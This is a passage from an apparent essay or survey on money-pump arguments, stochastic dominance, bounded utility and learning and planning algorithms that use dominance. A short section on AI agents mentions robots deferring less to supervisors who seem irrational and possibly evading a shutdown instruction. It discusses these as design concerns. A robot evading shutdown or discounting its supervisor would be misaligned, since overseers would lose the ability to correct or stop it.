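Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) opens with a version of the earliest money-pump example, from 1955. A new professor prefers contract A (full professor, $5,000) to B (associate professor, $5,500), B to C (assistant professor, $6,000), and C to A. Starting with A, the professor pays the dean $20 to swap it for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. The professor now has the original contract back and is $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the trades.

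### Why a sure loss counts against an agent

The loss is supposed to be a sign that the professor's preferences are irrational. The argument can't be that cyclic preferences lose people money in practice, since hardly anyone meets such a dean. By the professor's own standards, the result is worse than refusing every offer, and bad luck can't explain it because nothing was uncertain. The argument must also rule out ignorance. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz describes the exploiter as a clever bookie who doesn't know more than the agent, and Gustafsson requires the agent to know the whole sequence of offers in advance.

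But an agent that knows the sequence can look ahead and refuse the first swap. The usual answer is to put the payment first. Suppose the dean offers to let the professor keep A, with no further offers, for $20. If the professor refuses, the dean will offer B in exchange for A, and then, if refused again, C. At the last offer the professor would take C over A, so at the one before, the professor would take B to avoid ending up with C. Refusing to pay therefore means getting B, and the professor prefers A minus $20. So the professor pays $20 to keep A, though refusing all three offers would have kept it for free. In Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, the rational move always ends the game, so the argument needn't assume that an agent would still expect itself to be rational after making an irrational move.

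An agent can also defend itself by making a plan and sticking to it, even when it later prefers to do something else. How much it sacrifices by doing so varies greatly between the four approaches. It also matters whether an agent's preferences force it to take the loss or merely allow it to. An exploiter can rely on a money pump only if the agent's preferences force the loss, but an agent whose preferences allow it to ruin itself is still hardly safe.

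### From 100 to a ticket to 99

Suppose an agent whose only rule is stochastic dominance holds a sure 100. If someone offers it a St. Petersburg ticket in exchange, it may accept, since neither option dominates the other. If someone then offers it a sure 99 for the ticket, it may accept for the same reason, and so end with 99 when it could have kept 100.

The loss can be far larger than 1, because the rule permits the agent to swap a sure trillion for the ticket and then the ticket for 8. Background uncertainty sets only a low floor on the sure payoff the agent may accept for the ticket. With the Laplace background of scale 166.9 used earlier, the ticket dominates any sure payoff below about 7.7, so the agent can't swap it for 7, but the rule still permits both swaps for sure payoffs above that level.

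A natural defence is for the agent never to take an option dominated by one it earlier refused or gave up. For example, if it has given up 100, it refuses 99. The agent always has a permitted option, because it can keep what it has. As long as it has followed the rule at each step, nothing it has refused or given up dominates what it holds.

The defence requires the agent to remember its history and makes its choices depend on it. An agent that received its ticket as a gift may sell it for 99, while an agent that traded 100 for an identical ticket may not, although they have the same beliefs, goals and prospects. Gustafsson objects that this treats a sunk cost as a reason. Once the 100 is gone, the agent is choosing only between the ticket and 99, and it doesn't prefer the ticket. On this view the mistake was the first swap, which exposed the agent to a possible loss with no prospect of anything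 it prefers to 100.

That diagnosis leads to a pump that forces a loss. The agent starts with 100 and knows that these offers will come in order, each only if it has refused the ones before:

1. Pay 1 and leave with 99.
2. Leave with 98.
3. Leave with the ticket.
4. Leave with the ticket minus 1, or else keep the 100.

At the fourth offer the agent might choose either option. Refusing the third offer could therefore leave it with the ticket minus 1, which is worse than the ticket, and could not get it anything it prefers to the ticket. So a cautious agent takes the ticket at the third offer. The second offer is then in effect a choice between 98 and the ticket, and the agent might choose either. Refusing the first offer could therefore lead to 98 and could not lead to anything the agent prefers to 99. So it pays 1 at the first offer, though it could have kept 100 by refusing every offer.

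An agent that remembers what it has refused escapes this pump. After turning down the ticket it would not take the ticket minus 1, and after turning down 99 it would not take 98, so it has no reason to be cautious. Gustafsson denies that this helps, because it would not be irrational to break the habit when the time came. He may be right about what rationality requires, but that matters less to someone designing an agent. The rule permits refusing 99, so the designer can build in the refusal without ever making the agent act against a preference.

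A more practical weakness is that remembering past options only stops the agent from ending up with something dominated by an option it gave up. It may still give up a trillion for the ticket. Its rule then requires it to refuse every sure offer below a trillion, so it will probably collect 2 or 4 from the ticket.

### Choices that are fine separately

Comparing each option with earlier ones is not enough when the results of several choices add up. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman devised this pair of choices:

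- First choice: a sure gain of 240, or a 25% chance of 1,000.
- Second choice: a sure loss of 750, or a 75% chance of losing 1,000.

In each of the two choices, neither option dominates the other, and many people take the sure gain and the risky loss. Together these give a 25% chance of gaining 240 and a 75% chance of losing 760. The two rejected options together give the same chances of gaining 250 and losing 750, so each outcome is better by 10.

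Evaluating each choice on its own like this is called narrow bracketing. The economists Matthew Rabin and Georg Weizsäcker proved in 2009 that, for almost any agent that does this, some pair of simple, independent choices will lead to a dominated combination. The exceptions are agents whose aversion to risk stays the same however much they already have.

A wide background removes this particular trap for an agent that follows only dominance, though higher stakes bring it back. With a Laplace scale above about 9,200, the 25% chance of 1,000 dominates the sure 240, so the agent can't choose the 240, which is the first of the two choices that make up the trap.

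A more general fix is to apply the rule to whole policies. A policy specifies in advance what the agent will do at every choice, given what it has learned by then. If the agent picks and follows a policy that no other available policy dominates, the overall result can't be dominated. This rules out swapping 100 for the ticket and then the ticket for 99, as well as taking the sure gain with the risky loss.

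An agent following such a policy never has to choose a dominated option along the way. If the plan prescribed a dominated course after some event with positive probability, replacing that course with one that dominates it would produce a plan that dominated the original from the start, because mixing lotteries preserves dominance. The policy therefore has an advantage over unbounded expected utility and most forms of truncation, which can require the agent to depart from its plan.

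Planning over whole policies protects the agent only against offers it foresees. When an unexpected offer arrives, the agent has to rely on remembering what it gave up. Such planning also takes a lot of computation, and it leaves the rule just as permissive about a single long shot.

### A fresh ticket always looks better

An agent that ranks the St. Petersburg game above every finite payoff always prefers an unplayed ticket to one whose result it knows. This exposes it to a money pump in which its preferences require it to trade. Whatever its ticket turns out to pay, the agent will give up the prize and a fee of 10 for a fresh ticket. It therefore knows at the outset that it will end up with a fresh ticket minus 10, which is stochastically dominated by the ticket it already holds.

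An agent that looks ahead pays sooner. If it can pay 5 before learning its ticket's result to avoid exchanging the ticket later, it will, because its current ticket minus 5 is better than a fresh one minus 10. If it doesn't look ahead and the offers keep coming, it pays 10 for a fresh ticket every round and never collects a prize.

Goodsell proved that the principles behind this ranking are consistent, but the money pump still works against an agent that follows them, because the agent violates Russell and Isaacs's sure-thing principle for countably many cases.

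Dominance alone requires much less. With a background of scale 166.9 and a fee of 1, it requires the agent to swap a result of 2 or 4, because the agent then gives up a total of 3 or 5, which is below 7.7. The agent may keep any result of 8 or more. Swapping only the poor results is sensible, and nobody can turn that policy into a sure loss. Dominance also allows an agent that decides one result at a time to swap every result and end up with the dominated fresh ticket. An agent that chooses whole policies may not do this, because never swapping dominates always swapping.

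### McGee's Dutch book

A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent finds acceptable one by one but that together guarantee a loss. McGee constructed one in 1999 against agents with unbounded utility. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) presents it as follows. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands tails, and each bet applies only in the cases listed.

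| Bet | Loses | Wins | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 if tails never comes | 3 if tails comes on toss 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 4 if on toss 1 | 9 if on toss 2 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 10 if on toss 2 | 21 if on toss 3 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 22 if on toss 3 | 45 if on toss 4 | 0.0625 |

The list of bets is infinite, and each bet has a positive expectation. But each loss is 1 more than the gain on the previous bet. For example, if tails first comes on toss 2, the agent wins 9 on one bet and loses 10 on the next. Taking all the bets therefore loses exactly 1 whatever happens, even though their separate expectations add up to 2.

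Any finite number of the bets is favourable. Together, the first ten have a 511 in 512 chance of losing 1 and a 1 in 1,024 chance of winning 3,069, which gives a total expectation just under 2.

Arntzenius and colleagues deny that this shows any irrationality, and argue from a case that involves no gambling. Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve may take as many as she likes, but God will expel her from the Garden if she takes infinitely many. Whichever other pieces she takes, adding piece 1 gives her more apple and doesn't affect whether she is expelled. The same is true of every other piece, but if she takes them all, God expels her.

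If Eve decides everything at once, she should take some large finite number of pieces. No number is best, as is common when there are infinitely many options. Even if each piece is worth taking, it doesn't follow that she should take them all, and the same is true of the bets on McGee's list.

Suppose Eve must decide about each piece separately, can't bind herself to stop, and can't influence her later choices through her present one. Then she is right to accept each piece, even though she ends up outside the Garden. Arntzenius and colleagues compare her to an infinite line of advisers in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece. None of them makes a mistake, but they can't coordinate. On this account, Eve's inability to bind herself is a misfortune.

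Gustafsson disagrees about infinite sequences. In his example, each trade adds money, refusing a trade ends the game, and accepting every trade leaves the agent worse off than it began. If rationality required accepting them all, the agent would foresee the loss at the first offer and refuse. That seems right for his example, but Eve can't end the sequence by refusing piece 1 of the apple. If she expects to take all the other pieces, she will be expelled anyway and may as well have the extra one. Refusing one of McGee's bets doesn't end the sequence either.

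The reply to McGee is good, but it works less well against the pump with fresh tickets, where the agent makes only one or two choices. Arntzenius and colleagues discuss a similar case with two tickets, A and B. If A is worth 1, the minimum, B is worth 2. If A is worth some larger amount x, B is worth 2x with probability 3/7 and x/2 with probability 4/7, for an average of 8x/7. The same holds with A and B swapped. An agent that learns A's value pays a cent to switch to B. If it then forgets A's value and learns B's, it pays a cent to switch back. It has lost two cents, even though it compared finite expectations each time.

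They again advise binding oneself in advance, and they hold that an agent that can't do so is rational but unlucky. But the professor with the three contracts could say the same. If being unable to bind oneself excuses a sure loss over two decisions, it is hard to see why it shouldn't also excuse cyclic preferences. Someone who finds ordinary money pumps convincing therefore has reason to count this one, but not McGee's, against unbounded expected utility.

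### Paying to avoid a good offer

Kosonen (2024), in *Probability discounting and money pumps*, shows that ignoring small probabilities also exposes an agent to exploitation. The more serious of the paper's two money pumps relies on the agent violating independence. An agent that ignores outcomes with a probability below 2% prefers a coin toss for 1,000 to a sure 10. But it also prefers a 3% chance of 10, which it values at 0.3, to a 1.5% chance of 1,000, which it values at 0.

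The agent holds the 3% chance of 10. It knows that if it wins, someone will offer to swap the 10 for the coin toss for 1,000, and that it will accept. So it in effect holds a 1.5% chance of 1,000, which it values at nothing. For a fee of 0.1, it can have the 3% chance of 10 without the later offer. It pays, because it values that chance at 0.2 after the fee, although it could have had the same chance for free by refusing both offers. An expected value maximiser would want to keep the later offer, which raises the expected value from 0.3 to 15.

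The other pump exploits the threshold. With a threshold of one in a million, a chance of exactly one in a million of winning a billion is worth about 1,000 to the agent. If that chance falls by one part in a million, it is worth nothing. The agent will therefore pay up to nearly 1,000 to raise the probability by 10^−12, which adds only 0.001 in expected value. Kosonen finds this less worrying, since the agent at least gets something in return. Partly discounting probabilities just above the threshold would make the jump less abrupt, but a larger prize can offset the discount.

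An agent can avoid the first pump by ignoring later choices, since it then keeps its 3% chance and pays nothing. But it can still be exploited if the offers come in reverse order. Starting with the 1.5% chance of 1,000, it pays to swap this for the 3% chance of 10. If that chance comes up, it swaps the 10 for the coin toss. Overall, it has paid a fee and still has only a 1.5% chance of 1,000.

A short-sighted agent can also end up gambling on probabilities it meant to ignore. In another of Kosonen's examples, an agent that ignores probabilities below a threshold just under 1% risks a cent for a 1% chance of $10. If it wins, it risks the $10 for a 1% chance of $10,000, and then the $10,000 for a 1% chance of $10 million. Each gamble looks good on its own, but the agent's initial chance of winning all three is one in a million.

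Making a plan and keeping to it blocks the pump, since the agent can resolve to keep the 10. But the agent would also resolve to take some terrible gambles, such as the earlier toss between winning 1 and losing a million, and would then have to go through with them even when it could decline without losing anything. Evaluating similar choices together, as Monton and Nicholas Smith suggest, doesn't help either, because these pumps don't depend on repetition. Kosonen concludes that the independence pump greatly undermines the case for ignoring small probabilities.

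Capping payoffs at a fixed level and taking the expectation avoids this kind of exploitation, because the rule is a form of expected utility and satisfies independence. But an agent using it may swap a payoff above the cap for a smaller one unless the agent breaks ties by dominance.

### What a bounded utility function still needs

An agent with a bounded utility function is safe from all the finite pumps if it applies one fixed function to its total payoff, including fees. A policy that is certain to leave the agent with a lower total payoff than another has a lower expected utility, so the agent doesn't choose it. The plan that is best at the start also remains best whatever the agent learns later, even if there are infinitely many possible results, so the agent doesn't need to be able to commit to it in advance.

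With u(x) = x/(|x| + c) and c = 100, a fresh ticket minus a fee of 1 is worth the same as a sure 5.6, so the agent swaps a result of 2 or 4 and keeps anything higher. When offered McGee's bets one at a time, it takes the first two and refuses the rest, because the growing prizes then add too little utility to offset the losses.

The protection disappears if the agent applies the function to each choice separately. With c = 1,000, it values the sure gain of 240 at 0.194 and the 25% chance of 1,000 at 0.125, so it takes the sure gain. It values the sure loss of 750 at −0.429 and the risky loss at −0.375, so it takes the risky loss and ends up with the dominated pair. If it applies the same function to the combined results, it takes both gambles. Changing the curve can't fix this, by Rabin and Weizsäcker's theorem, because no function bounded on both sides has the same risk aversion at every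 level of wealth. An agent that treats its current position as zero at every new choice is therefore exploitable however tightly its utility is bounded.

Satan's apple also remains a problem when utilities are bounded, because one apple contains only a bounded amount of pleasure. Incoherent beliefs can still be exploited too. Arntzenius and colleagues imagine that the angel Gabriel thinks God will pick one of infinitely many planets, each with the same infinitesimal probability. For each planet n, Satan offers a bet on which Gabriel loses 2 if God picks that planet and wins 1/2^n otherwise. Each bet looks favourable to him, but if he takes them all, he loses more than 1 whichever planet God picks, even though no single payoff is large.

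Bounded utility doesn't protect groups either. The bookie can divide McGee's bets among infinitely many people so that each risks a dollar to win more than two, at slightly favourable odds. They all have reason to accept, whatever the bounds on their utilities, and the bookie is still certain to gain a dollar.

### Would an AI agent keep its preferences incomplete?

For safety reasons, some researchers want AI systems to have incomplete preferences. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, study a robot that learns what a human wants from her choices. A human who has to choose between options she finds incomparable may pick at random and choose differently the next time. They prove that she will then look irrational to the robot, and a robot has less reason to defer to a supervisor who looks irrational.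 They conclude that the model of her preferences should allow for incomparability.

Common training methods discourage a system from treating options as incomparable, even before anyone tries to exploit it. Benavoli and colleagues point out that people who compare a language model's answers usually have to pick one and cannot say that the answers are incomparable. A reward model fitted to their choices then ranks all the answers by giving each one a number.

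Pressure to avoid losses need not make preferences complete. An agent without memory might buy the St. Petersburg ticket for at most 8 and sell it for at least 50. An exploiter can't profit by selling it a ticket and buying it back, because the agent's buying price is below its selling price. Yet the agent doesn't rank the ticket against a sure 20, and keeps whichever it already has. Training that penalised only sure losses would stop the agent from buying at more than its selling price, but wouldn't close the gap between the two prices.

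Penalizing missed gains in training would push the agent somewhat toward closing the gap. Suppose it has 20 and could swap that for the ticket and then the ticket for 21. If it considers one swap at a time, it refuses the first and misses a sure gain of 1. Training might teach it to set a single price for the ticket or to look ahead. An agent that looks ahead can take the gain without ranking the ticket against 20, because making both swaps dominates keeping the 20. Which of these a real system would learn needs to be tested, but it probably depends on how much memory and foresight its designers give it.

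Benavoli and colleagues also want a shutdown instruction to take absolute priority over a robot's other tasks, so that no gain on a task could make up for evading it. If that priority extends to risks, the robot will sacrifice any amount of useful work to reduce the chance of disobedience, however small the reduction. Gustafsson's argument for continuity uses much the same pattern. He calls it almost a money pump, since the exploiter collects a fixed payment for an arbitrarily small change in probability. A designer might reasonably accept that kind of exploitability to get a robot that shuts down when told to.

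## What a machine can compute and learn

Whatever decision rule an agent follows, it has to compute its choices in finite time and usually has to learn the probabilities from data.

### Checking dominance when the probabilities are known

Suppose two lotteries each have a finite list of payoffs with known probabilities. An agent can check whether A first-order dominates B as follows:

1. Put the payoffs of both lotteries in one list and sort it from lowest to highest.
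2. Go through the list, keeping a running total of each lottery's probability so far.
3. Compare the totals after each distinct payoff. A dominates B if A's total is never higher than B's and is lower at least once.

For example, suppose A pays 0, 5 or 20 with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and B pays 0, 5 or 12 with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3.

| Payoff | A's running total | B's running total |
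|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 12 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 20 | 1 | 1 |

A dominates B. But if we move 0.001 of B's probability from 12 to 21, B's cumulative probability at 20 falls to 0.999, and A no longer dominates.

Checking for stochastic dominance between gambles with n payoffs in total requires sorting the payoffs, which takes time proportional to n log n, and then making a single pass through them, so even a million payoffs are manageable. A Laplace background adds little work. Between two neighbouring payoffs, the difference between the survival functions at level v has the form p + q e^(v/b) + s e^(−v/b). This has the same sign as a quadratic in e^(v/b), which the agent can solve exactly.

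Second-order dominance is just as easy to check. If two different lotteries A and B each have n equally likely payoffs, A dominates B when the sum of A's j lowest payoffs is at least the sum of B's j lowest for every j from 1 to n.

Searching a continuous range of options, such as all possible investment portfolios, is harder. In 2003 Darinka Dentcheva and Andrzej Ruszczyński proposed maximising an ordinary objective, such as expected payoff, over the options that second-order dominate a fixed benchmark Y. Suppose that there are finitely many scenarios, that scenario i has probability p_i, and that the option pays x_i in it. If the benchmark's possible payoffs are y_1, y_2 and so on, the constraint becomes a set of linear inequalities with one extra variable s_ij for each pair:

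s_ij ≥ y_j − x_i, s_ij ≥ 0, and Σ_i p_i s_ij ≤ E[(y_j − Y)+] for every j.

Each s_ij is at least the option's shortfall below y_j in scenario i, so the last inequality limits the option's average shortfall below y_j. Checking only the benchmark's own payoffs is enough because, between adjacent payoffs, the benchmark's average shortfall is a straight line and the option's is convex. If the option's average shortfall is no higher than the benchmark's at both payoffs, it is therefore no higher between them.

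If x_i depends linearly on the decision, as it does for portfolios, this is a linear program. An options-portfolio problem in *Stochastic arbitrage with market index options* (2022) took 3.82 seconds on average to solve with one earlier formulation. But according to *Learning to Optimize with Stochastic Dominance Constraints* (2022), the number of extra variables grows with the square of the number of scenarios, so 1,000 scenarios need about a million. First-order constraints also require yes-or-no variables, which generally make the problem much harder to solve.

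Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Expectations* that a fixed benchmark doesn't guarantee an undominated choice. Two options can both beat the benchmark and tie on the objective even though one dominates the other.

### When the sample mean keeps growing

An agent that knows a lottery only from past results would normally estimate its expectation by averaging them. With a tail exponent of 1 or less, the average does not converge, because the largest result dominates it. For example, in 1,000 draws from a Pareto lottery with exponent 0.5 and a minimum payoff of 1, the largest payoff has an even chance of exceeding 2.08 million, which would add more than 2,080 to the average. In a million draws, the largest payoff has an even chance of adding more than 2.08 million to the average. More data therefore makes the estimate larger but not more accurate.

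Statisticians have better estimators for heavy tails. *Bandits with heavy tail* (2012) studies three of them in bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards. A truncated mean removes extreme observations, with a limit that rises as data accumulate. The median-of-means splits the data into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of the averages. Olivier Catoni's estimator smoothly reduces the influence of extreme values. These estimators work even if the variance is infinite, but they require a finite mean. With the Pareto lottery above, doubling the block size roughly doubles the median-of-means.

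Genalti and Metelli (2026) keep the finite-mean requirement in *Parameter-Free Heavy-Tailed Bandits* by assuming that the average of |X|^(1+ε) is finite for some positive ε. They study how much worse an algorithm performs when it doesn't know ε or the size of that average. They prove that, for a fixed ε, an algorithm that isn't given a bound on the average faces a sharp trade-off between doing well on each particular problem and doing well in the worst case.

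### What a sample can and can't show about dominance

A distribution function is much easier to learn than a mean. Let F_n(t) be the share of n independent draws that are t or less. Aryeh Dvoretzky, Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved a bound in 1956 that, with a constant Pascal Massart found in 1990, is

P(|F_n(t) − F(t)| > ε for some t) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

The bound holds for every distribution, however heavy its tails. 18,445 draws are enough to keep the error to at most 0.01 at every payoff level, with 95% confidence.

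Estimating probabilities to within 0.01 is useless where they are far below 0.01, and dominance has to hold there too. Suppose that A dominates B. Let B′ be the same as B except for a one-in-a-billion chance of a payoff so large that A has a smaller chance of reaching it. Then A doesn't dominate B′, but a million draws from B′ have a 99.9% chance of never including that payoff.

We can make the extra chance as small as we like, so a test that wrongly certifies dominance at most 5% of the time, whatever the distributions, can't certify a true case of dominance more than 5% of the time either. R. R. Bahadur and Leonard Savage proved in 1956 that useful tests about means are impossible for much the same reason.

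Showing that A doesn't dominate B is easier than showing that it does, because it takes only one payoff level that B is clearly more likely to reach. This is awkward for the dominance-only rule because, without assumptions about the tails, an agent can learn from data that the rule permits an option but never that it forbids one.

Dominance is easier to learn from data when the background distribution is known. With a Laplace background of scale b, accepting a gamble X with a limited range dominates declining it if the mean of e^(−X/b) is less than 1. Because e^(−X/b) is bounded, an agent can use a finite sample to put confidence limits on its mean. For the earlier gamble of 2 or −1 at even odds, with b = 10, the mean is 0.962. After 200 observed plays, an agent that knew only the range of the gamble's payoffs could usually be 95% confident that the mean was below 1.

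### How much data the other rules need

Bounded utility is well suited to learning from samples. If utility lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives the same bound as above for the error in the average utility of n draws, so 18,445 draws again give an error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence. With the utility function x/(x + 100), an error within that limit would put the estimated worth of a St. Petersburg ticket between about 5.4 and 7.7, compared with the true value of 6.6.

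A higher c makes the agent less timid, but the agent then needs more data. With c = 1 million, the ticket's utility is 0.0000194, and Hoeffding's bound requires about 490 billion plays to estimate this to within 10%. Bounds that use the variance reduce the number to a few million plays, but it still grows almost in proportion to c.

Capping payoffs at a million gives similar figures. In the worst case, Hoeffding's bound requires 1.8 trillion draws to estimate the mean of a non-negative lottery to within 1. An agent that cuts a millionth of the probability from each tail needs enough data to locate the cutoffs, and a million draws have a 37% chance of including nothing from the top millionth.

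To estimate extended expected value when two options share a heavy-tailed background, an agent needs paired outcomes from both options. Meacham's rule matches two lotteries by quantile and averages the differences. With two separate samples of equal size, this gives exactly the difference between the sample means, so the shared background doesn't cancel. In a simulator, the agent can run both options with the same random numbers and subtract the results pair by pair. This cancels the shared background, as in Colyvan's relative expectation theory, and ordinary averaging works if the difference has a finite mean. An agent in the real world sees only the result of the option it chose, so it can't form these pairs.

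### Almost stochastic dominance

Since a tiny violation in a tail is enough to prevent dominance, Moshe Leshno and Haim Levy proposed in 2002 that we should tolerate small ones. In the notation of Tarsney's Sufficiency Theorem, U is the area where A's survival function is above B's and D is the area where it is below. A almost dominates B with tolerance ε if

D/(U + D) ≤ ε.

In the earlier choice between a sure 10 and an even chance of 0 or 11, the sure 10's advantage has area 0.5 × 10 = 5 and its disadvantage has area 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The violation is therefore 0.5/5.5, or about 9%, which is within a tolerance of 10%, so the rule ranks the sure 10 higher.

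Tarsney's theorem gives a justification for this idea. Its condition, U/D > r, is the same as D/(U + D) < 1/(1 + r). If the background density never changes by more than a factor of r across the range of payoffs, adding the background turns almost dominance with any tolerance below 1/(1 + r) into full dominance.

Without a background, however, a tolerance of ε means that expected utility maximisers need not all agree. Leshno and Levy show that agreement is guaranteed only among those whose utility functions have a steepest slope at most 1/ε − 1 times the shallowest, or 9 times for a tolerance of 10%. The slope of a bounded utility function falls towards zero as payoffs grow, so if payoffs have no upper limit, every positive tolerance excludes all such functions.

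Almost stochastic dominance leads to fanaticism. At a tolerance of 1%, a one-in-a-billion chance of 100 billion almost dominates a sure payoff of 1, and at smaller tolerances, the same holds for a large enough prize. The St. Petersburg game almost dominates every sure payoff at every positive tolerance, because the area between the two cumulative distributions is infinite where the game is better.

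Machine-learning researchers mostly use a version that squares the gaps between the quantiles. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (2023) defines the violation as the share of the total squared gap that lies where A's quantile is lower than B's. Squaring makes the rule even more sensitive to long shots. With a tolerance of 1%, a one-in-a-billion chance of 315,000 beats a sure 1, although its expected value is only 0.0003. This sensitivity hardly matters for benchmark scores between 0 and 1, but it would make the rule terrible for unbounded payoffs. The rule can also fail to give an answer when tails are heavy, because the total squared gap may be infinite.

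### Planning with a partial order

Most planning algorithms rely on Richard Bellman's recursion. The value of a state is the value of the best action available there. An action's value is its expected reward plus the average value of the states that may follow. The algorithm can work backwards from the end and store one number per state.

Dominance often doesn't identify a single best action, so the algorithm has to store a set of undominated lotteries for each state. It can safely discard dominated lotteries as it goes, because mixing lotteries preserves dominance, but the number that remain is still a problem.

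Suppose an agent can accept or decline a fair bet at each step, with stakes of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Every plan has an expected total of 0, and a lottery with a finite mean can dominate another only if its mean is higher, so no plan dominates any other. After 20 steps there are 1,048,576 different undominated plans, not counting plans that react to earlier results. An expected value maximiser could keep any one of them and discard the rest.

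Röpke, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making*, measured how fast such sets grow in randomly generated problems. Each policy had two kinds of payoff, which makes dominance rarer than with one.

| States | Actions | Steps | Undominated policies | Average runtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 13 | 1 minute 21 seconds |
| 10 | 3 | 5 | 372 | 1 hour 49 minutes |
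| 15 | 4 | 7 | 639 | 17 hours 1 minute |

These averages probably understate the growth, since the algorithm merged similar distributions during learning whenever a set grew beyond 10, 15 or 20 members. Röpke and colleagues also used a linear program to remove policies that a random mixture of other policies dominates. When there is only one kind of payoff, this removes only policies that no expected utility maximiser would choose. The linear program left 96% of the undominated policies in the smallest problems and 53% in the largest.

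Even one policy's distribution can take a lot of memory to store, because the number of possible totals can grow exponentially with the number of steps. A common solution is to keep N evenly spaced quantiles. Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023) show in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* that the resulting error is at most the number of steps times the range of possible totals, divided by 2N. If the range is infinite, this bound places no limit on the error.

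### Keeping track of the total so far

A bounded utility function restores a complete ranking, but its choices depend on how much the agent already has, so the agent can't plan from the current state alone. With the utility function x/(x + 100), for example, an agent that has earned nothing prefers a sure 100 to an even chance of 250 or nothing, but one that has earned 10,000 prefers the gamble.

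Marthe and colleagues prove that only linear and exponential utility functions avoid this in general, if the agent doesn't discount later rewards. The exponential case also gives a test for dominance. With a Laplace background and limited payoffs, some policy dominates doing nothing if and only if E[e^(−X/b)] is at most 1 for some policy that isn't certain to change nothing. A planner can minimise this expectation with an ordinary recursion, because when X is a sum of rewards, e^(−X/b) is a product with one factor for each step.

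Discounting complicates the recursion. *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (2026) reports finding no earlier dynamic programming method for the best stationary policy (one that always acts the same way in the same state) in that setting.

For other utility functions, the planner can add the accumulated reward to the state. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, call this added quantity stock. They prove that with it, dynamic programming can maximise any expected utility of the total reward over a finite number of undiscounted steps. The number of states grows moderately. If each of 100 steps gives a whole-number reward from 0 to 10, the planner needs at most 1,001 copies of each state.

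With discounting, their guarantees cover only utility functions whose rankings stay the same when all payoffs are multiplied by the discount factor. No bounded, strictly increasing function has this property. Over a finite number of steps, an agent can avoid this restriction by also recording how much it currently discounts new rewards.

Ávila Pires and colleagues combined stock with a deep reinforcement learning method and tested it on small grid worlds and the Atari game Pong. In Pong, one trained agent could aim for different scores depending on the initial stock. Their proofs require every reward to have a finite mean, with one limit for all states and actions, although bounded utility is well defined without that assumption.

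### Systems that use dominance

Planning research first used stochastic dominance mainly as a constraint. *Stochastic dominance-constrained Markov decision processes* (2012) limits an agent to policies whose long-run rewards dominate a benchmark in the sense of second-order stochastic dominance.

Martin, Lyskawinski and colleagues (2019), in *Stochastically Dominant Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, used second-order dominance to choose actions during training. Their agent learns a distribution of future reward for each action, represented by a set of sample points, and takes an action that dominates all the others. If no action does, it picks one at random. In a grid world with a cliff, two routes had the same average reward, but one had fixed rewards and the other had slightly random ones. The agent learned to take the predictable route, and it fell off the cliff less often during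 training than agents that focused on a fixed share of the worst outcomes. The policy it was training still maximised expected reward, and the experiment clipped the random rewards to between −10 and 10.

Cen and colleagues instead search for a solution that no other solution dominates. They measure how far one distribution is from dominating another over a fixed interval of payoffs, and keep moving to a new solution as long as it improves on the current one by a set margin. This resembles the dominance-only rule, but the interval excludes the parts of the tails that make heavy-tailed lotteries difficult. In supervised learning, reinforcement learning and portfolio choice, they report performance similar to risk-neutral training, with better trade-offs against risk.

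*Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a method for inferring rewards from behaviour. The method penalises violations of first-order dominance during learning because the full condition is hard to enforce. The paper's definition of dominance covers only variables with finite means.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed recent experiment with a language model. The existing Safe RLHF method trains a model on human preferences while limiting the average harmfulness of its answers, as scored by a separate cost model. Chittepu and colleagues replaced this limit with a constraint based on first-order dominance over the model's starting version. They also tried variants that give more weight to the most harmful answers.

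They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, three times with each method. The cost model classified 55% of the starting model's answers as safe, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF, 92% for the version that weighted all quantiles equally, and 97% for the best weighted version, which counted only the upper tail of costs. Another language model then compared answers in pairs on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training. The equally weighted version won 38% of comparisons with Safe RLHF and lost 40%. A version that gave exponentially more weight to harmful answers won 28% against it and lost 20%.

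The improvement therefore seems to come from emphasising the tail more than from dominance itself. The constraint doesn't guarantee dominance. It adds up the amounts by which the new model's costs are lower at each quantile and requires the sum to reach a target. Large cost reductions on ordinary answers can meet the target even if the worst answers become worse.

*Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport* (2024) takes another approach and applies dominance to the model's probabilities. It aims for the increases in probability that training gives preferred answers to dominate the increases it gives rejected ones.

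Cutting tails is also practical in training. *OrderGrad* (Parmas, Kim and colleagues, 2026) sorts the rewards in each batch and gives each rank a chosen weight, so a model can train on a median or a trimmed mean. The extra calculation takes about a millisecond for a batch of 10,000. In experiments on mathematical problems, models trained on the average reward of the top few answers in each group solved more problems within a fixed number of attempts than models trained on the reward of the single best answer.

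OrderGrad is perhaps the most promising of these methods for rewards with infinite means, because the middle-ranked rewards in a group can have finite means even when the reward distribution doesn't. With a tail exponent of 0.5, the largest and second-largest rewards in a group have infinite expected values, but the third-largest has a finite one. An objective that ignores the top two ranks would therefore be well defined if the lower tail is light.

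None of these systems appears to have been tested on rewards with an infinite mean. Most of the experiments used scores, clipped rewards or small discrete problems, and much of the theory assumes a finite mean or a limited range. This work shows that dominance can help control ordinary risks, but it provides almost no evidence about how dominance would work in the cases that motivated Tarsney's proposal.

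### Comparing models by dominance

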